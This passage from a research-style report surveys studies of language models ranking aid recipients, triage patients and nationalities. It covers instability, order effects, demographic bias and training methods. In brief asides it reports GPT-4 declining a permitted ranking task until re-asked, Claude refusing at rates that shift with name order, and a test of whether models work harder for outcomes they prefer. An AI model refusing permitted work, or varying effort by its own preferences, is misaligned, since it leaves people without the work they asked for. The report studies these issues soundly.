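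The model saw two households at a time and had to give one transitional housing (a longer stay with support from a caseworker) and the other a bed in an emergency shelter. The researchers repeated this for about 40% of all possible pairs, or about 21,000 comparisons for the single adults. They then used a method called rank centrality to turn the wins and losses into a ranking. The method models a walk that repeatedly moves from one household to another that beat it. A household's score is the share of time the walk spends there, which is highest for households that beat many others.

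Each model ranked each group twice. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, and between each ranking and the VI-SPDAT, a vulnerability score that more than a thousand North American communities have used.

| | Llama, run 1 with run 2 | DeepSeek, run 1 with run 2 | Llama with VI-SPDAT (two runs) | DeepSeek with VI-SPDAT (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
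| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Under the same bell-curve assumption used for Togo, two runs of the same model put the same household first in 51% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A family's place in the queue would therefore have depended heavily on which run the caseworker used.

Llama's two rankings of families had a correlation of only 0.13, which limits the correlation of either with any other measure, even a perfect measure of need, to about 0.36, the square root of 0.13. This inconsistency partly explains the weak agreement with the VI-SPDAT. But all six of Llama's correlations with the VI-SPDAT were negative, so the stable part of its ranking leaned slightly towards people the VI-SPDAT rates as less vulnerable.

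The VI-SPDAT is not a reliable measure of need either. Critics say it oversimplifies people's problems and is biased against some groups, and caseworkers often depart from it. Among single adults, the VI-SPDAT ranked someone who received intensive housing help above someone who didn't 69% of the time, and Llama did so about 62% of the time. For families and young people, no ranking did much better than chance. Disagreement with the VI-SPDAT therefore doesn't prove that a model is wrong. It is stronger evidence of error when a model ranks the same files differently in two runs, because at least one of the orders must be wrong.

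Pokharel and colleagues also estimated which answers had most influenced each ranking. These answers differed greatly from one run to the next. Sleeping in a car had opposite effects on families' priority in Llama's first and second rankings. Unanswered questions were often among the strongest influences, which would be dangerous in camps like Kenya's, where many people refused the first assessment out of fear.

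### Favouring need or favouring outcome

The researchers also tested eight other models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on ten pairs of households from an earlier study of 458 people recruited online. They could use commercial models because this information was already public. Some versions of the test included each household's predicted risk (low, medium or high) of becoming homeless again within two years.

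A choice is "vulnerability-oriented" if it gives the better housing to the household at higher risk, and "outcome-oriented" if it gives it to the one at lower risk. The outcome score is the percentage of choices that are outcome-oriented. When the models were given only facts such as income and disability, they usually made the same choice each time a pair was repeated, but they favoured the higher-risk household in some pairs and the lower-risk household in others. When they were given only the predictions, each model consistently followed one orientation, and seven of the eight favoured the lower-risk household. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest kind of model in the test, favoured the higher-risk household and had an outcome score of 6.

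Choosing the household with the lower risk is a serious fault if judged by need alone, especially since the models were told that providers decide based on household need and available resources. It is also a poor way to maximize benefit, because it favors people who are likely to do well regardless of how much the aid helps them. A household whose risk is low in either kind of housing gains much less from the better one than a household whose risk would fall from high to medium.

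The people in the earlier study also divided into these two camps, so the models' choices were not unusual by human standards. GPT-4 at first declined to choose on the grounds that it was not qualified, and the researchers repeated the question until it chose. All eight models are now old, but the result still gives an agency a reason to check how its assistant uses risk predictions, because the same prediction can move a household up or down the list.

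### Exchange rates between lives

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim about language models and nationality. It infers that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

The researchers described two outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries, and asked the model which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. The model had to answer A or B and was never asked for an exchange rate. They asked each question with the options in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first option would cancel out.

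They then fitted a Thurstonian model to thousands of choices to estimate each outcome's average utility. This model assumes that an outcome's utility varies along a bell curve. The chance that the language model chooses one outcome over another depends on the gap between their average utilities, divided by the combined spread of the two curves. If the gap equals the combined spread, the language model chooses the outcome with the higher average utility about 84% of the time.

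In the last step, they fitted a curve for each country that shows how utility rises with the number of people saved, N:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate is the number of Americans whose rescue has the same utility as the rescue of one Japanese person. Since ln(1) is 0, the utility of saving one Japanese person is simply b for Japan. Setting the American curve equal to that value gives

N = exp((b for Japan − b for the US) / a for the US)

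Suppose the two values of b differ by 2.3. The exchange rate is then 10 if a is 1, about 3 if a is 2, and about 100 if a is 0.5. A modest lean towards one country can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate when a model's choices respond little to the number of people saved, so a ratio of ten to one is a poor guide to how many people the model would leave to die in a real decision.

The wording is also a problem, because asking which state of the world is better differs from asking whom to rescue. News that ten people in Tokyo had survived a famine would be alarming, because it would mean there had been a famine in Tokyo. The question about terminal illness is less affected, since people everywhere die of disease, but it still isn't worded so that choosing one group means abandoning the other.

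### A neutral answer and time to reason

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated part of the experiment but let the model say it had no preference, and the main findings did not replicate. In other tests, they reversed the order of the answer options or asked for words instead of numbers. These trivial changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in surveys of real people. Mazeika has since said the exchange rates come much closer to one when models reason before they answer.

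These objections are strong enough to reject the claim that GPT-4o holds a settled view that a Japanese life is worth ten American ones, but the practical problem remains. A caseworker who asks for a ranking forces a choice, and many programs accept only an ordered list. Someone has to come first even if the two files differ only in nationality, and GPT-4o's choices in that situation were not random. If an assistant could report a tie, the agency could draw lots instead.

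GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, shows similar leanings. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rescuing 60 Ethiopians and rescuing 60 people from the Democratic Republic of Congo had some of the highest fitted utilities for the model, while rescuing one Saudi was near the bottom. The comparison exaggerates the effect of nationality, because 60 people should count for more than one.

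The same paper also tested whether such utilities affect what a model does. Judges compared pieces of work linked to high-utility and low-utility outcomes without knowing which was which. The main result was null, and more than half of the 8,400 pairs had no winner. A model may therefore rank outcomes in a questionnaire without working any harder for the ones it ranks highly. This is reassuring if an assistant drafts letters for applicants, but much less so if it ranks them, because its task is then to give the same kind of answer as in the questionnaire.

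### Requesters from richer and poorer countries

The exchange rates don't show whether a model favours certain nationalities or assumes that people from poor countries need more help. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) separated these two explanations in *Need or Reputation?*. They had five models play a professor who could share a paywalled article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. One person came from the Global North, a group of 32 mostly rich countries, and the other from the Global South, a group of 80 mostly poorer ones. The two requests were otherwise identical. They used 307,200 prompts to cover every such pair of countries, in both orders and at four levels of academic seniority.

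The table shows how often each model chose the person from the Global South. The last column is a statistical estimate of that rate when the two people's countries have the same income per person.

| | South listed second (median) | South listed first (median) | Average of both orders | At equal income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 92% | 87% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 92% | 81% | 48% |
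| GPT-4o | 68% | 81% | 75% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 52% | 30% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 2% | 20% | 15% | 11–13% |

The three large models chose mostly by income. If the Southern country was ten times richer, the odds of their choosing its requester were nine to ten times lower. They chose people from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda in nearly every comparison, but seldom chose people from Qatar or Kuwait. The two small models favoured the North even when incomes were equal. When the models explained their choices, they often cited limited resources for choosing the South, and they cited strong academic traditions for choosing the North. The models wrote these reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not explain the choice.

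National income, like a household's region in a proxy means test, is some evidence of need but can mislead about an individual. A well-funded researcher in Kampala may have better library access than an unpaid one in Lisbon, yet these models would nearly always rank the Kampala researcher higher. The experiment gave the models no facts about people's means, so it can't show whether they would set nationality aside if they had those facts. An aid agency would need to know this because its files contain such information.

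The order of the two names had a large effect. Listing the Southern requester first multiplied the odds of choosing that person by 4.5, averaged over all the models. Llama chose the first person listed in 75% of cases. A closely related model produced the unstable rankings in St. Louis, and a similar tendency to favor whoever is listed first may have contributed to them.

Claude declined to choose in 3.3% of cases, typically explaining that a choice based only on nationality would be discrimination. That is the right answer under impartiality, but Claude gave it far more often when the Northern requester came first (5.7%) than when the Southern one did (1.0%). In a pilot without forced scarcity, all five models approved every request from either region, so the bias appeared only when there was not enough for both.

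The advantage for poorer countries can reverse when the question changes. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models how much compensation a person should get for a 60-minute delay, changing only the person's country. Across 193 countries, the models recommended the most for Europeans and usually the least for Africans. Some gap is reasonable if compensation is meant to replace earnings, because wages differ. But the models undervalued time in Asia and South America even relative to incomes there. An agency that asked a model to rank flood victims by their losses might therefore get nearly the opposite order from an agency that asked who most needed help.

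### Emergency patients with one fact changed

The largest body of evidence comes from hospitals, because nurses already sort emergency patients by urgency and researchers can compare a model's choices with theirs. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. They wrote 32 versions of each case, changing the patient's background but not the medical facts, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025).

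The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which summarizes the results, reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for others. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, and no clinical reasoning or guideline justified them.

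Young and Matthews (2026) focused on sex in *EQUITRIAGE*. They took real records from a Boston hospital, added invented first names and made a second version of 9,346 cases with the opposite sex and a matching name. Five models then rated each version on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs life-saving treatment at once) to 5 (can safely wait). The second and third columns below use their reported ratios to split the pairs whose ratings differed by the direction of the difference. The last column shows the results when they repeated the test without name, age and sex.

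| | Pairs with different ratings | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Different ratings after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

DeepSeek had the clearest bias against women, and the bias was strongest for chest pain. When two chest pain cases differed only in the patient's sex, it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in 10. Gemini's bias against women was weaker, and the other three models showed little or none.

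With name, age and sex removed, as in the last column, the two versions of a case should be practically the same text. If a model still rates them differently, the most likely cause is that its ratings vary from one run to the next. Most of Nemotron's changes therefore look like noise, and so do many of DeepSeek's. Young and Matthews measured that noise directly only for Gemini, which changed 0.4% of its ratings when given the same 500 cases twice. The difference between the two directions is better evidence of bias than the total number of changes.

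Noise that affects men and women equally doesn't favor either sex, but it still harms patients by making their place in the queue partly a matter of luck. The models also made large errors unrelated to sex. They matched the nurse's rating in only 35% to 44% of cases, though they were usually within one level. Gemini gave level 2 to 78% of the patients whom nurses had placed at level 1. For the priority check, this failure to separate dying patients from very ill ones matters more than anything in the table.

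DeepSeek also shows why calibration is a weak safeguard. Among patients it placed at the same urgency level, the hospital had admitted almost the same share of women as of men, differing by at most 1.3 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at those figures would have cleared the model with the strongest bias in the study. Calibration compares groups of real patients, while a swap test compares a patient with an altered copy of the same file.

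When the models were asked to reason step by step, all five agreed less with nurses, and four changed their ratings more often after a swap. Gemini put 93% of patients at the most urgent level, which is too many for the ratings to be useful in ordering a queue. These results seem to conflict with Mazeika's remark that reasoning evens out the exchange rates between lives. The triage models don't normally reason before answering, so models trained to do so may behave differently. But an agency can't assume that a ranking is fair because the model shows its reasoning.

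A model can also learn bias from the people it imitates. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, trained a model on past triage decisions at a hospital in Bordeaux. Its ratings matched the recorded decisions about as well as experts' ratings match each other. When the researchers swapped the patient's sex, the female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely to get a less severe rating. In American records, the difference was 2.2 points.

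Those effects are small, and Guerra-Adames and colleagues present them as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that nurses harm women. Young and Matthews describe their effects as substantially larger, but they compare ratios with percentage points. When both are measured in percentage points, the net gap against women is 1.7 points for Gemini and 4.4 for DeepSeek, so only DeepSeek's is clearly larger than the nurses'.

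### Clues that remain after names and sex are removed

In the Bordeaux study, the gap disappeared when Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained their model on records with no sex markers. Removing information about sex also partly worked for DeepSeek, whose remaining changes no longer went against women more often than men.

DeepSeek's result was less clear-cut when Young and Matthews removed name and sex but kept age, which a nurse needs to know. Changes against women then outnumbered those against men by 1.25 to 1. Young and Matthews suspect that age, alone or combined with the medical details, contributes to the bias. However, they compared each stripped file with the original labelled one, so part of the imbalance may come from removing the label. They also cite Zhang's finding that other details in clinical notes can trigger bias even after a patient's identity has been removed.

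There are many more clues to a person's poverty or social status than to their sex. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested such clues on 352 records of children in emergency care. Ten models rated each case first without social information, then with one added line, such as the family's insurance or housing. The instructions listed these traits and told the models to ignore them. The table shows how often each line changed the rating from Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model.

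| Added line | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 18% | 1% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 3% | 16% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14% | 2% |
| Low-income neighbourhood | 3% | 9% |
| Speaks English | 14% | 5% |
| Needs an interpreter | 9% | 17% |

Signs of comfort lowered a child's urgency rating and signs of hardship raised it, much as in Omar's study. The line about speaking English changed almost a fifth of the ratings, although it gives a nurse no information about a child's illness. Some of the changes therefore came from adding any text at all, so comparing two opposite lines measures bias more cleanly than using either line alone.

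Larger models were not safer. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model tested, changed its urgency rating in 53% of cases after Aljohani and colleagues added a line about race or language. MedGemma-27B-Text, a medical model, changed its rating in 72%. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on about 117,000 triage cases changed the fewest ratings, at 5%. A model could get such a low figure by ignoring all new information, so they also added real danger signs. The trained model raised the urgency of every case when they added a seizure and of 89% when they added new confusion.

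An agency can't take a hospital's list of traits that must not affect priority and apply it to food or cash. Poverty is mostly irrelevant to how soon a child needs a doctor in an emergency, but homelessness is direct evidence of need in a cash programme and should move a family up the list.

### Ranking someone too low and too high

Hospitals call it undertriage when a patient gets too low a priority and overtriage when the priority is too high. Undertriage is usually more dangerous, since a patient with a heart attack may die in the waiting room. Aljohani and colleagues therefore report the two separately, which reveals faults that an average would hide. Their specially trained model was consistent overall, but it rated 11% of cases as less urgent when a line mentioned a busy night or weekend, even though this doesn't change how ill a patient is.

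When aid can reach only a fixed number of families, overtriage (ranking a family above its actual need) always disadvantages another family. Suppose an agency can help 30 of 100 families, and a model moves the family with the 40th greatest need up to 10th. Thirty families each drop one rank, and the family with the 30th greatest need gets no help. If the model instead moves the family with the 10th greatest need down to 40th, that family gets no help, and the family with the 31st greatest need gets help instead.

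Each mistake denies one family aid. In the first case, that family is slightly worse off than the one that receives aid, and in the second it is much worse off. Ranking people too low is therefore worse when they are in the greatest need. But a model that moves every homeless patient up also makes other patients wait, and some of them may be sicker.

### Small models, newer models and real agencies

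The findings on nationality come from several generations of models. GPT-4o is old, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini date from 2026 and also favoured people from poor countries. Their successors probably do too, though the strength of the tendency could easily have changed. The instability in St. Louis tells us less about current systems because it comes from two very small models. Seven of the ten models that Aljohani and colleagues tested gave identical ratings in five repeated runs. GPT-OSS-120B was one of them, so a model can be consistent across runs and still answer differently when somebody adds an irrelevant line.

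Small models will probably remain in use for longer than their age suggests, because they can run offline on a laptop and keep confidential files out of a company's data centre. Pokharel and colleagues chose them for these reasons, and staff in a refugee camp have the same reasons to use them. In *Need or Reputation?*, the small models were the ones that favoured people from richer countries.

Even the St. Louis study, which used real people's answers, was not a field trial, because no caseworker saw the rankings and nobody's housing depended on them. Researchers testing an assistant in an aid agency would also have to record when staff overrule it and whether the families it ranked low were less hungry.

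## Training an assistant to rank by need

A language model not trained to rank by need will rank by whatever else it has learned, such as national income or the order of the names. An agency can teach it better criteria through examples, comparisons or written rules. Alternatively, the agency can use the model only to read the case files and rank the cases with a simpler method.

### Four sources to learn from

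| Source | What the system learns to reproduce | Checks most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Measured need, such as a food survey | The survey's measure | Priority, if the measure misses a kind of need; coverage, if the survey missed people |
| Past staff decisions | Staff habits, including favouritism | Non-discrimination and coverage |
| People's stated judgements about who comes first | What most of those asked prefer | Priority and non-discrimination |
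| A written policy | The policy as the model interprets it | Whichever checks the policy breaks or leaves open |

Only measured need can prove a ranking wrong. If a survey finds that a household the system placed near the bottom hasn't eaten for two days, the ranking is wrong. But the survey measure used as the training label can be a poor stand-in for need, and interviewers skip places that are too dangerous to visit.

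Records of past aid decisions are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect, but a model trained on them learns to predict whom staff helped rather than who needed help most. The Bordeaux triage model, for example, reproduced a small bias against women. Such a model also picks up the effects of past budgets, because a family refused when money was short looks less needy than an identical family accepted when there was more. The records also leave out people who never reached the aid desk.

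Nowak writes that with stated judgements "there is no answer key". People may favour their own group or those they consider deserving. But no survey can settle how much hunger today should count against hunger in three months, and for questions like that there is no better source than people's judgements.

Applicants can read and dispute a written policy. But a computer will apply a bad policy as faithfully as a good one, and "help the neediest first" doesn't specify which of the five meanings of need to use, so a model given only that sentence has to choose one.

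### Steering a model with instructions

The cheapest way to apply a policy is to write it into the model's instructions. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested this on 62 invented medical triage scenarios. Cognitive scientists wrote each scenario so that the possible choices showed a high or low level of some attribute of the decision-maker. Three of the six attributes bear directly on impartiality:

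- *Fairness* means valuing nobody more because of their group, identity or past actions.
- *Utilitarianism* means doing the most good overall, which can mean withholding care from patients it is unlikely to help.
- *Moral desert* means favouring patients with more moral merit, such as someone hurt while helping others.

To steer a model, the researchers gave it a paragraph that defined one attribute and described how a person with a high or low level of it behaves. In a stronger version, they asked the model five times with the "high" paragraph and five times with the "low" one, and counted answers given under the opposite instruction as votes against. With voting, Llama 2 13B made a choice that matched the requested level 83% of the time for high levels and 86% for low levels. Falcon 7B did so less than half the time for both.

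*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for comparing steered and unsteered models on these scenarios. In one of them, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are more serious. Without steering, Mistral 7B treated the thief first because of the severity of the injuries. When told to value moral desert highly, the same model treated the other person first because that person had more "moral merit".

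The unsteered answer is the impartial one. A doctor bound by the Geneva Conventions may put one patient before another only for urgent medical reasons, and theft is not a medical reason. An aid agency could make the same mistake by giving lower priority to families who ignored an evacuation order or whose sons joined the wrong militia. Instructions can help an assistant stay impartial, although here a single paragraph of them was enough to bias its answer.

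The published scores in the table show how often each steered model made the choice it was told to make. A model scores well for obeying in either direction, so the scores don't measure impartiality.

| | Fairness | Moral desert | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 83% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 75% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67% | 67% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 67% | 74% |

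Each score combines requests for a high and a low level of the attribute, so a model that always chose fairly, even when told to favour its friends, would score only 50% on fairness. There are only six fairness scenarios, each tested at both levels, so one answer changes the score by about eight percentage points.

Even perfect steering toward fairness wouldn't ensure that an assistant ranks patients by need, because a lottery among all of them would also count as fair. The assistant's instruction has to include both parts of impartiality, which are that identity doesn't count and that the most urgent need comes first. The agency should treat this instruction as policy, publish it, and prevent individual caseworkers from changing it.

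### Learning from pairwise comparisons

Developers commonly train chatbots by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They then fit a score, u, to every answer so that the scores predict the choices:

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

If two answers have equal scores, each is expected to win half the time, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other is expected to win 73% of the time. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. An agency could collect comparisons between households in the same way and rank the households by their fitted scores.

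The formula assumes that everyone shares one scale and that disagreements are random errors. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when people disagree for reasons that aren't in the model's data. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less, which spares most users a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they depend on.

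The same thing could happen in a refugee camp. Suppose 100 residents judge whether a water delivery should go first to a large family or to a man in a wheelchair. Eighty of them rate the family's need slightly higher, at 6 out of 10 against 5. The other twenty know that the path to the tap is too steep for a wheelchair, so they rate the man's need at 10 and the family's at 5. The man's average rating is higher, at 6.0 against 5.8. But the comparisons record only whom each resident ranked higher, not by how much. A model fitted to them treats the twenty residents' knowledge as noise and scores the family higher by ln 4, or about 1.4.

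Collecting more comparisons would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average ratings from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly anyone feels. They also prove that, with enough data on every pair, the fitted scores follow a *Borda count*, a voting rule that orders options by the average share of comparisons each wins against the others.

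A Borda count can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head-to-head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes. Suppose 60 judges rank three households A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but if a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, B wins the Borda count by 140 points to A's 120.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
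|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B comes first even though most judges rank A above both B and C. If C leaves the camp, A moves to first place, although nothing about A or B has changed. The method also rewards lying. If the 60 judges who put A first falsely rank C above B, B's average drops to 40% and A wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that people judged the option by different standards. In a test on chatbot data, the model could explain 89% of the variation when all raters judged helpfulness and 77% when all judged harmlessness, but 53% when the researchers mixed the two sets.

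An agency could use wide ranges to find households that a person should look at again. The researchers next chose answers by the low end of the range. When prompts were manipulative, this cut the rate at which their model preferred harmful answers from 25% to 13%. An agency should not rank households this way, because it would push the man in the wheelchair further down the list because people disagreed about him.

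### AllotNet's queue

AllotNet, a model Nowak described in a November 2026 paper, is designed to keep such disagreements visible. It is meant to learn from an online study in which people divide a budget that is always too small among invented beneficiaries. The model has eight sets of weights on seven moral criteria, and each set represents one type of judge. A small network uses a participant's role, language, country and other details to estimate how far each type applies. The planner still needs a single set of weights to rank real households, so someone has to settle the disagreement, but they can do it openly.

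AllotNet has so far been trained only on simulated people, who made about 93 million choices. It recovered exactly the order of importance that Nowak had given the seven criteria. This is a good test of the software but an easy one, because the simulated people made choices in the same mathematical form that the model assumes. Twelve real people answered questions before the study launched, but Nowak excludes their answers as internal testing. The names of the criteria are secret until August 2030 so that future participants don't learn how the study scores them, which means an agency couldn't yet defend a ranking based on these criteria to applicants.

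To build a queue, AllotNet first turns each household's intake answers into scores on the criteria, using written rules that anyone with the specification can read. It then considers up to 81 aid plans for each household that differ in size, length, payment schedule and form (cash, vouchers or food). A second network predicts how each plan would change the household's situation. The planner estimates how much need each plan would meet and how long the gain would last, divides by the cost, and adds the plans with the best value until the budget runs out. A person then reviews the queue. Under Nowak's governing rule, the system "may not reject anyone on its own".

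In a test with 400,000 synthetic households and $12 million, 272,508 households couldn't fully meet their basic needs, and 109,650 of them (40%) received a plan. Of the 1,000 households with the highest need scores, 384 (38%) received one. The neediest households were therefore no more likely to receive a plan than the average household with unmet needs. Nowak uses three cases to show why.

| | Rank by need | Basic needs unmet | Monthly cost of basic needs | Plan |
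|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 82% | $79 | $32 a month for three months |
| B | 281 | 97% | $272 | None |
| C | 221,544 | 6% | $106 | $6 a month for three months |

The planner assigns the same value to closing a given proportional gap for a household of two as for a household of eight, but the larger household costs more to help. It therefore favours small households and small gaps. Nowak acknowledges that the queue ranks by need met per dollar rather than by need. This ranking fails the priority check, and it also maximizes benefit poorly because the calculation ignores how many people each plan would feed.

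The rule against rejection protects households less than it appears to. The planner spent almost the entire budget, so the 162,858 households with unmet needs and no plan would get nothing unless a reviewer took money from someone in the queue. A reviewer who sees only the proposed plans has no reason to do that.

Nowak also tried limiting the planner to the 30% of households with the highest need scores. In a synthetic test, the planner then missed 24% of the most food-insecure households, down from 36%. In the Kismayo survey, the share it missed rose from 23% to 38%, partly because it helped fewer households (345 instead of 479).

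### A simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues, who estimated GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives, also tried to change a model's preferences, which they call *utility control*. They aimed to match the judgement of a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen to represent the population, but they simulated the citizens with a language model.

For each of 12,746 questions about which of two outcomes is better, the researchers drew six profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation and income, and randomly assigned each a political party. Llama 3.3 70B played the six citizens and voted. If four of the six preferred the first outcome, the target was a 67% chance of choosing it. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match these targets, while penalizing changes to how it internally processed ordinary text. On questions held back from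 training, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell.

The experiment shows that developers can change a model's stated preferences and that the change carries over to new questions. It is much weaker evidence that an aid agency should trust the new preferences. The simulated citizens voted without discussion, and all were meant to represent Americans, who are poorly placed to rank families in Dadaab. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) distinguishes two standards for simulated deliberation: whether it is balanced, inclusive and responsive to reasons, and whether it resembles what real people do. A model's agreement with the simulated assembly doesn't show that the assembly met either standard.

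A real assembly could still vote to put citizens before foreigners, and an impartial agency would have to refuse. An assembly of people affected by the crisis would be more useful for questions that impartiality doesn't settle, such as how to weigh skipping a meal today against running out of food next month.

### Training on swapped case files

Developers can also train directly for the non-discrimination check. They run swap tests during training and penalize the model whenever its answer changes.

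In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary chatbot answers. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference mattered for a correct answer. Standard training improved the answers overall but widened the gap in quality between groups. Part of the problem was the reward model, which grades answers during training. It gave the same answer a higher grade when the prompt described a white or male person.

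Demir and colleagues add a penalty to the training on pairs of prompts where a trait such as race or gender should not matter. The simplest penalty is half the squared gap between the average grades of the two sets of answers. Because grades given under different prompts aren't comparable, the fuller version swaps words such as "she" and "he" in one set of answers, then grades both sets under the same prompt. They report smaller gaps with no loss of overall quality, and the models still adapted their answers where race or gender was relevant. A ranking assistant would be easier to train this way, since the developer could compare its two need scores directly.

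Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) give reasons for caution in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They used four methods to train two small models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four methods reduced the influence of wrong hints, but they reduced the influence of correct hints about as much. The hint always came before the question during training, and when the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints.

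Similarly, an assistant trained to ignore nationality might still react to it in a caseworker's closing remark. It might also ignore nationality when it matters, such as when a government already feeds its own citizens in the camp. The developer should therefore vary where the trait appears in the file and include pairs in which it affects need. Including such pairs may work better for aid than for hints. Gupta and colleagues found that adjusting one method's training to account for correct hints mostly weakened the method. But a case file can show whether a trait affects need, such as whether a wheelchair will keep someone from reaching a food distribution, while a bare hint contains nothing that shows whether it is right.

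Swapped files alone can't teach a model to rank households by need, because a model that gives every household a score of 50 passes every swap. The training also needs pairs in which one household is clearly worse off and must be ranked first.

### Let the model read and a formula rank

An agency can avoid many of these problems by using the language model only to read the case notes and fill in a short form about need. A published formula then turns each form into a score, and a person decides what to do with the resulting ranking.

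Suppose a programme will provide food for 12 weeks. Its form has three fields, and the formula is

Need score = 4 × days with skipped meals in the past week + 3 × weeks of the next 12 without food + 10 if anyone is malnourished

A caseworker writes that a woman and her children have skipped meals on five days this week, that her husband has left to look for work, and that the youngest child "looks thin".

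| Field | What the model finds | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Days with skipped meals | 5 | 20 |
| Weeks without food | Not stated | 0 to 36 |
| Malnourished member | Unclear | 0 or 10 |

The household's score could be from 20 to 66. If the last available place will go to a household with about 45 points, treating the blanks as zeros would exclude this family. The program instead asks the caseworker how long the family's food will last and requests a measurement of the child's arm, a standard test for malnutrition. The family has food for two weeks and expects no help, which adds 30 points. The child is malnourished, which adds 10 and brings the score to 60.

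The program needs to ask only when an answer could change the result. A family that already has 50 points, for example, is above the line whatever the missing answer is. If people won't answer, as happened in Kenya's camps, the agency should send someone those people trust and keep a place open in the meantime. It should not give refusals the maximum score, because that would reward people for hiding what they have.

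Filling blanks with guesses is also risky. In an early version of AllotNet, Nowak replaced missing survey answers with answers drawn at random from other households. In three surveys, the random draw determined whether 11% to 22% of households ranked among the neediest 15%. Nowak then gave borrowed answers no weight, which made the ranking stable. But a family still loses out if its missing answer would have shown hardship, so it is better to ask for the answer when there is time.

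*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the published method closest to this design. A language model lists the possible actions and the facts that bear on each, gives every fact a weight, drops those with very low weights, and adds up the rest. On an enlarged set of 200 triage scenarios, GPT-4o made the requested kind of choice 79% of the time with this method, compared with 69% with the best ordinary prompting. Llama 3.1 8B barely improved.

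Most of GPT-4o's gain came from requests for low levels of an attribute. It followed 22% of these when asked directly, 50% with the best ordinary prompting and 68% with the new method. Some of these requests are harmless, such as to be less averse to risk, but others are requests to be unfair. The method therefore made the model follow instructions more often without making it more impartial. People who checked the method's steps found it reliable at extracting facts and weaker at scoring them. That is a good reason for an agency to have the model extract the facts and to set the weights itself in a published formula.

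Each source of training can then serve the purpose it suits. The written policy determines the fields. The judgements of people in the camp can help to set the weights, which here count one future week without food as much as three-quarters of a day with skipped meals. A survey can test whether households with high scores are hungrier. The model can practise reading notes on past files, without learning whom staff preferred to help.

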